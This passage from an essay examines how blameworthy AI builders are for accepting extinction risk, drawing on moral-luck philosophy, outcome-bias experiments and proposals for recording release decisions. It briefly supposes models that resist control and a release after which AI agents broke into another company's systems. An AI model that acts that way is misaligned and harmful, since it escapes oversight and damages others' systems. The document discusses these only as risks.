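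The confident engineer's position is much worse if he has avoided finding out about the risk. Suppose his company has tested a new model for signs that it would resist control, and he decides not to read the results because he might feel obliged to object. Under the Code, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it does not. The engineer may not think bad results are that likely. But recklessness requires only awareness of a substantial risk, and he would hardly avoid the results if he were sure they contained nothing alarming.

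Alexander and Ferzan's standard leads to a similar conclusion. If he thinks there is a 30% chance that the report describes a model with a 10% chance of killing everyone, he accepts a risk of at least 3% by continuing without reading it. He cannot claim to believe the danger is negligible, and his best reason for taking the risk is that he wants to avoid an awkward conversation. He is therefore at least as culpable as a colleague who read the report, found a 3% risk and carried on for the salary.

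The hardest case is someone who has deceived himself so thoroughly that he now sincerely puts the danger at one in 100,000. On Alexander and Ferzan's view, he is not culpable for a risk he no longer recognises. But he may be culpable for choices he made while he still had doubts, such as dropping a critic whose arguments troubled him or asking to be left off the safety team's mailing list. An engineer who has studied the strongest arguments for the danger and rejected them has a better defence, even if his estimate is the same.

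## Judging the builders once the outcome is known

On Alexander and Ferzan's view, an engineer who knowingly accepts a 3% risk of killing everyone is equally culpable whether or not anyone dies. Most people would find it hard to keep to that verdict, because they blame others more when something terrible happens. Whether they should is the problem of moral luck, which Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel set out in two 1976 papers.

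### The painter and the driver

Williams imagines a simplified version of the painter Paul Gauguin, who leaves his family to paint in Tahiti without knowing whether he will be any good. Williams thinks only success could justify the choice, by which he means rational rather than moral justification, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*. A successful Gauguin has some basis for thinking he was right to go, but his family can still complain, as Lang (2018) points out in *Gauguin's lucky escape*.

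If Gauguin drowns on the voyage to Tahiti, he never finds out whether he had talent, so he lacks a justification but hasn't been proved wrong. If he arrives and paints badly, his failure proves him wrong. Anthropic's founders made a similar bet when they relied on rivals to copy their precautions. If investors had withdrawn in the first year, nobody would have learned whether the bet was sound. If rivals have years to copy the precautions and don't, the founders were wrong about something that was supposed to justify the company. They are also risking far more than Gauguin did, because everyone's lives are at stake rather than one family's happiness.

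In *Moral Luck*, Nagel describes a truck driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If nothing happens, the driver has little to reproach himself for. If a child runs into the road and he cannot stop, he will blame himself for a death, although he was no more negligent and had no control over whether a child ran out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) uses two equally careless drivers, only one of whom has a child in his path. Our harsher judgement of that driver conflicts with the control principle, which holds that we can judge people morally only to the extent that what we judge them for depends on factors under their control.

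The drivers differ in luck about how things turned out, but people can also be lucky in their circumstances. Nagel's example is a man who leaves Germany on business in 1930 and lives harmlessly in Argentina, but who would have become a concentration camp officer if he had stayed. Similarly, an engineer who was turned down by OpenAI and now writes accounting software may have been just as willing to risk a catastrophe as the person who got the job.

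Nagel cannot resolve the conflict. The control principle seems right to him, but applied consistently it would rule out nearly all our moral judgements. He thinks luck especially affects how we judge political gambles. If Hitler had died of a heart attack after occupying the Sudetenland, the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain would still have betrayed the Czechs at Munich, but he would not be known for a great moral disaster. Yet Nagel also writes that some acts are "so risky, that no results can make them all right". He doesn't say how risky that is, but anyone who thinks taking a 10% chance of human extinction is such an act can judge the builders without waiting for the outcome.

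### Who will be left to judge

In the example of the careful lab, the total risk of extinction is 18%. That leaves an 82% chance that people survive, perhaps with new medicines and great wealth, and they may well thank the builders. In the other 18% of cases, nobody is left to blame them. So if extinction is the only danger, the gamble will have succeeded whenever anyone is alive to judge it.

The lab might deserve some of the thanks, since it lowered the risk from 20%. But people would have had an 80% chance of surviving without the lab, so most of those thanking it would owe it nothing. They would probably feel just as grateful if its rivals had hurried and the lab had raised the total risk to 20.25%.

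This makes praise and blame poor incentives. Builders have a strong reason to be careful because their own lives are at risk, but fear for their reputations adds nothing to that reason in the case of extinction. Expected outcomes may also affect how hard people work on precautions. Lewis and Simmons (2020), in *Prospective Outcome Bias*, found that people are more motivated to improve their chances of success when those chances are already high. A lab that cuts the risk of extinction from 60% to 55% saves as many lives in expectation as one that cuts it from 10% to 5%. If the finding also applies to precautions, staff at the first lab will be less motivated to reduce the risk.

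Blaming the builders has more effect if people survive the disaster. Holly Elmore, in *Holly's basilisk*, imagines a "warning shot", a disaster big enough to make the world stop AI development but small enough to survive. Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, predicts that courts will then try the builders and probably jail them, in what might be called "the Berkeley trials". Just as Nazi officers at Nuremberg said that they were only following orders, Elmore thinks AI companies will say that they acted because of what would have happened otherwise, and that this will sound lame to the victims.

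A reader commenting on the post expects the public to celebrate the companies' leaders and staff as heroes if the companies pause soon, and could accept that. After a serious but survivable disaster, the reader would demand an international tribunal.

Under this scheme, a researcher could be honored or prosecuted depending on whether a pause came a month before an accident or a month after. Someone who had argued for the pause would deserve some thanks, but a company that stopped only because a government forced it to would deserve very little. The offer of forgiveness may still be useful, because it gives builders a reason to stop early. The threat of a tribunal could backfire if people who feared prison hid small accidents that would have warned everyone else.

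### Why a safe record proves little

Survivors may also conclude that the danger was never serious. Suppose people think it equally likely that each new model carries a 2% risk of extinction and that it carries a 0.1% risk. The chance of surviving ten releases is about 82% at the higher risk and 99% at the lower one. After ten safe releases, the probability that the higher figure is correct is

0.82 / (0.82 + 0.99) = 0.45, or 45%.

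The probability was 50% before the first release and would still be about 34% after 35 safe ones. Even if each release carried an 8% risk, there would be roughly a 5% chance of getting through all 35 safely. Lipsitch and Inglesby used this kind of reasoning against the accident-free record of Fouchier's laboratories. For the same reason, the safe Trinity test was much weaker evidence than the calculations the physicists had made before it.

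Extinction poses a further difficulty because anyone alive to look back will see a record with no human extinctions, however large the risk was. A traffic authority can count crashes as well as safe journeys, but no one would survive a human extinction to count it.

Outcomes can sometimes teach us something, as Baron and Hershey (1988) explain in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. If you don't know how many cards in a deck are red, drawing a few gives you some idea. But this works only over a series of similar decisions, and a more capable AI model is more like a new deck than another card from the same one. Failures short of a catastrophe can be more informative. A release after which agents broke into another company's systems should not count as safe merely because nobody died.

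### How outcomes change people's judgements

Baron and Hershey also ran five experiments on how people judge decisions once they know the result. In the first, 20 students read about a 55-year-old man with chest pain. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. The students rated the quality of the doctor's thinking from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died.

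The students had the same information as the doctor, so the patient's death gave them no new information about the decision. Baron and Hershey later asked eight of them whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but on average those seven had given higher ratings to the decisions that turned out well. Twenty students is a small sample, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people and found the effect again.

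In another of the original experiments, 40 students judged choices between gambles after learning what the rejected option would have paid. They judged a choice more favorably when the rejected option turned out badly. Similarly, if a rival's model caused a disaster, the public might think more highly of a careful lab's decisions, even though those decisions were no wiser than before.

A good result can also make a risky act seem more acceptable. In *Moral Hindsight*, Fleischhut, Meder and Gigerenzer gave people moral dilemmas in which an action might have harmful side effects. Compared with participants who did not know the outcome, those who knew that no harm had followed judged the action more permissible, and those who knew that harm had followed judged it less permissible.

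The effect shrinks when people can compare the lucky case with the unlucky one. In *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery described two mothers who each leave a two-year-old beside a full bath for five minutes to answer the phone. Anna's son drowns and Beth's is fine. Among 196 people who read only one story, those who read about Anna judged the mother more harshly. But when another 95 people read both, 87% blamed the two mothers equally, and 64% thought they deserved the same punishment.

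Kneer and Machery traced much of the effect to estimates of risk. People who read only about Anna put the chance of an accident at 59% on average, compared with 47% for those who read only about Beth. They then thought that Anna, more than Beth, should have known better. People may likewise believe after a disaster that the danger was always obvious, or after a success that it was always small.

In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń tested ways to reduce this distortion in ten experiments with 2,043 people. In one story, a strawberry farmer spends her budget on new kitchens for her workers instead of temporary flood barriers. In one ending the river stays low, and in the other a flood kills a worker and two children. The table shows how much more harshly people judged her in the flood ending, in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual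 answers vary.

| What participants did or learned | Difference in blame | Difference in punishment |
|---|---|---|
| **Read one ending only** | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| **Estimated the risk before reading the ending** | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| **Read both possible endings, then learned which happened** | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| **Learned that an expert put the risk of a flood at 5%** | 0.38 | 0.63 |

Estimating the risk beforehand helped so little that chance could explain the improvement. The expert's figure worked best at correcting people's view of the risk itself. People given this figure judged the flood about equally likely and the farmer about equally negligent whichever ending they read, although more than half still put the risk above 5%.

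Punishment depended on the outcome even when people saw both cases together. Elmore may therefore be right to expect calls for trials after a survivable disaster, even from people who would admit that luckier companies had behaved no better.

### Equal blame for unequal results

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman tries to keep the control principle by separating how much a person is to blame, which he calls the degree of responsibility, from what the person is to blame for, which he calls its scope. *A Modal Solution to the Problem of Moral Luck* illustrates this with two people who shoot at a target, knowing that two girls are playing nearby. One bullet kills a girl and the other hits only the target. Only the first shooter is to blame for a death, but both took the same risk and are to blame to the same degree.

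Suppose two labs release equally dangerous models after equally poor testing, and one of the models helps someone start an epidemic that kills a million people. Zimmerman would say the labs are equally blameworthy, though only one is responsible for a million deaths. That lab may owe the victims' families a great deal that the luckier lab does not, but the luckier lab has no better claim to be trusted with another model.

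Zimmerman applies the same reasoning to circumstances, arguing that someone who would freely have done the same wrong in another person's position is as blameworthy as the person who did it, even if there is nothing in particular to blame them for. On this view, an engineer OpenAI turned down may be as much to blame as one it hired. This is hard to accept, partly because we seldom know what people would have done. The philosopher Nathan Hanna also gives the example of Jenny, who grew up in a peaceful utopia and never learned to resist tyranny. She would have collaborated with the Nazis if she had lived under them, but few people would think her as culpable as an actual collaborator.

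Other philosophers think results do add to blame. Michael Moore points out that we resent people more when they succeed in causing harm, and feel guiltier when we cause it ourselves. He thinks the best explanation is that people who cause harm really are more blameworthy. Tiffany sets out another argument against Zimmerman, which is that how much blame we deserve depends on how wrong our act was as well as on how responsible we were for it, and luck can determine whether we commit the worse offence.

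Kneer and Machery's results weaken Moore's argument, because most people no longer blamed Anna more than Beth once they could compare the two. Matthew Talbert raises a different objection, using a case in which two assassins shoot a man at once and either bullet would have killed him. Theories of causation disagree about whether each assassin contributed more to this death than if both bullets had been necessary. Talbert finds it implausible that we must settle that dispute before we can say how blameworthy the assassins are. It would be just as strange if the blame two labs deserved for ending the world on the same day depended on that dispute.

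Zimmerman's answer seems right for results, at least when the purpose of blame is to decide whom to trust. David Enoch gives the example of a basketball coach who must choose a player to take the last shot of a tied game. We can judge her choice by the odds she faced, whether or not the ball goes in, and Enoch argues that this judgment is a better guide to her future decisions than the score is. But a company that has caused a million deaths should not respond as if it had merely taken a risk. Susan Wolf describes a virtue of taking responsibility for the consequences of one's actions, beyond what strict blame requires, and a lab that lacked this virtue would be a worse lab.

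### Keeping a record of the decision

Judging builders by the odds they faced requires knowing what they believed when they acted. Baron and Hershey accept that, when outsiders don't know this, a bad outcome is reasonable evidence of a bad decision. AI companies keep much of their reasoning secret, so after an accident the public would have good reason to suspect carelessness. A dated record of that reasoning, made before each major release and held by someone outside the company, would give later judges better evidence.

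A judgment of the company should begin with its own estimate of the danger, including how it expected rivals to react. Suppose two labs are each in the position of the careful lab in the earlier example, where the total risk without it was 20%. The first expects its release to raise its rivals' risk to 21%, which gives a total of 18.75%. The second expects 23%, which gives 20.25%. Both release their models, and nothing goes wrong. The public sees two successes, but by its own estimate the second lab raised the total risk above 20%.

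The first lab might have reached its estimate by wishful thinking, so labs also need to record their reasons. They could note how rivals responded to the last two releases and which staff disagreed with the estimate. If a lab's stated reason for a release was to study a new danger, it cannot later defend the release by pointing to a medical discovery that nobody had predicted.

A judge would then look at the alternatives the company considered. If it compared releasing its model only with closing down, it left out the most useful options, such as waiting six months, releasing a weaker version or doing the same safety research on an older model. The company should record why it rejected each of these. It should also record the precautions it promised, what they would cost and what would make it withdraw the model, so that a judge can check whether it kept its word.

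Nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk directly, but a company could record forecasts of smaller failures. If it gave each of 200 possible failures a 5% chance, about ten should happen. If 40 do, anyone judging the company should doubt its estimates of larger dangers too. Accurate forecasts of small failures would be weaker evidence that those estimates are right, since the same skill may not carry over to a catastrophe.

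Companies might write such records for show, especially if prosecutors could use a high estimate as evidence of recklessness. An outside evaluator could compare the record with internal messages and ask staff privately for their own estimates. The evaluator would also need to examine releases that went well, because, as Baron and Hershey note, we do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policy decisions that turn out well. A regulator could correct for this by choosing at random which releases to investigate, before anyone knows how they will turn out.
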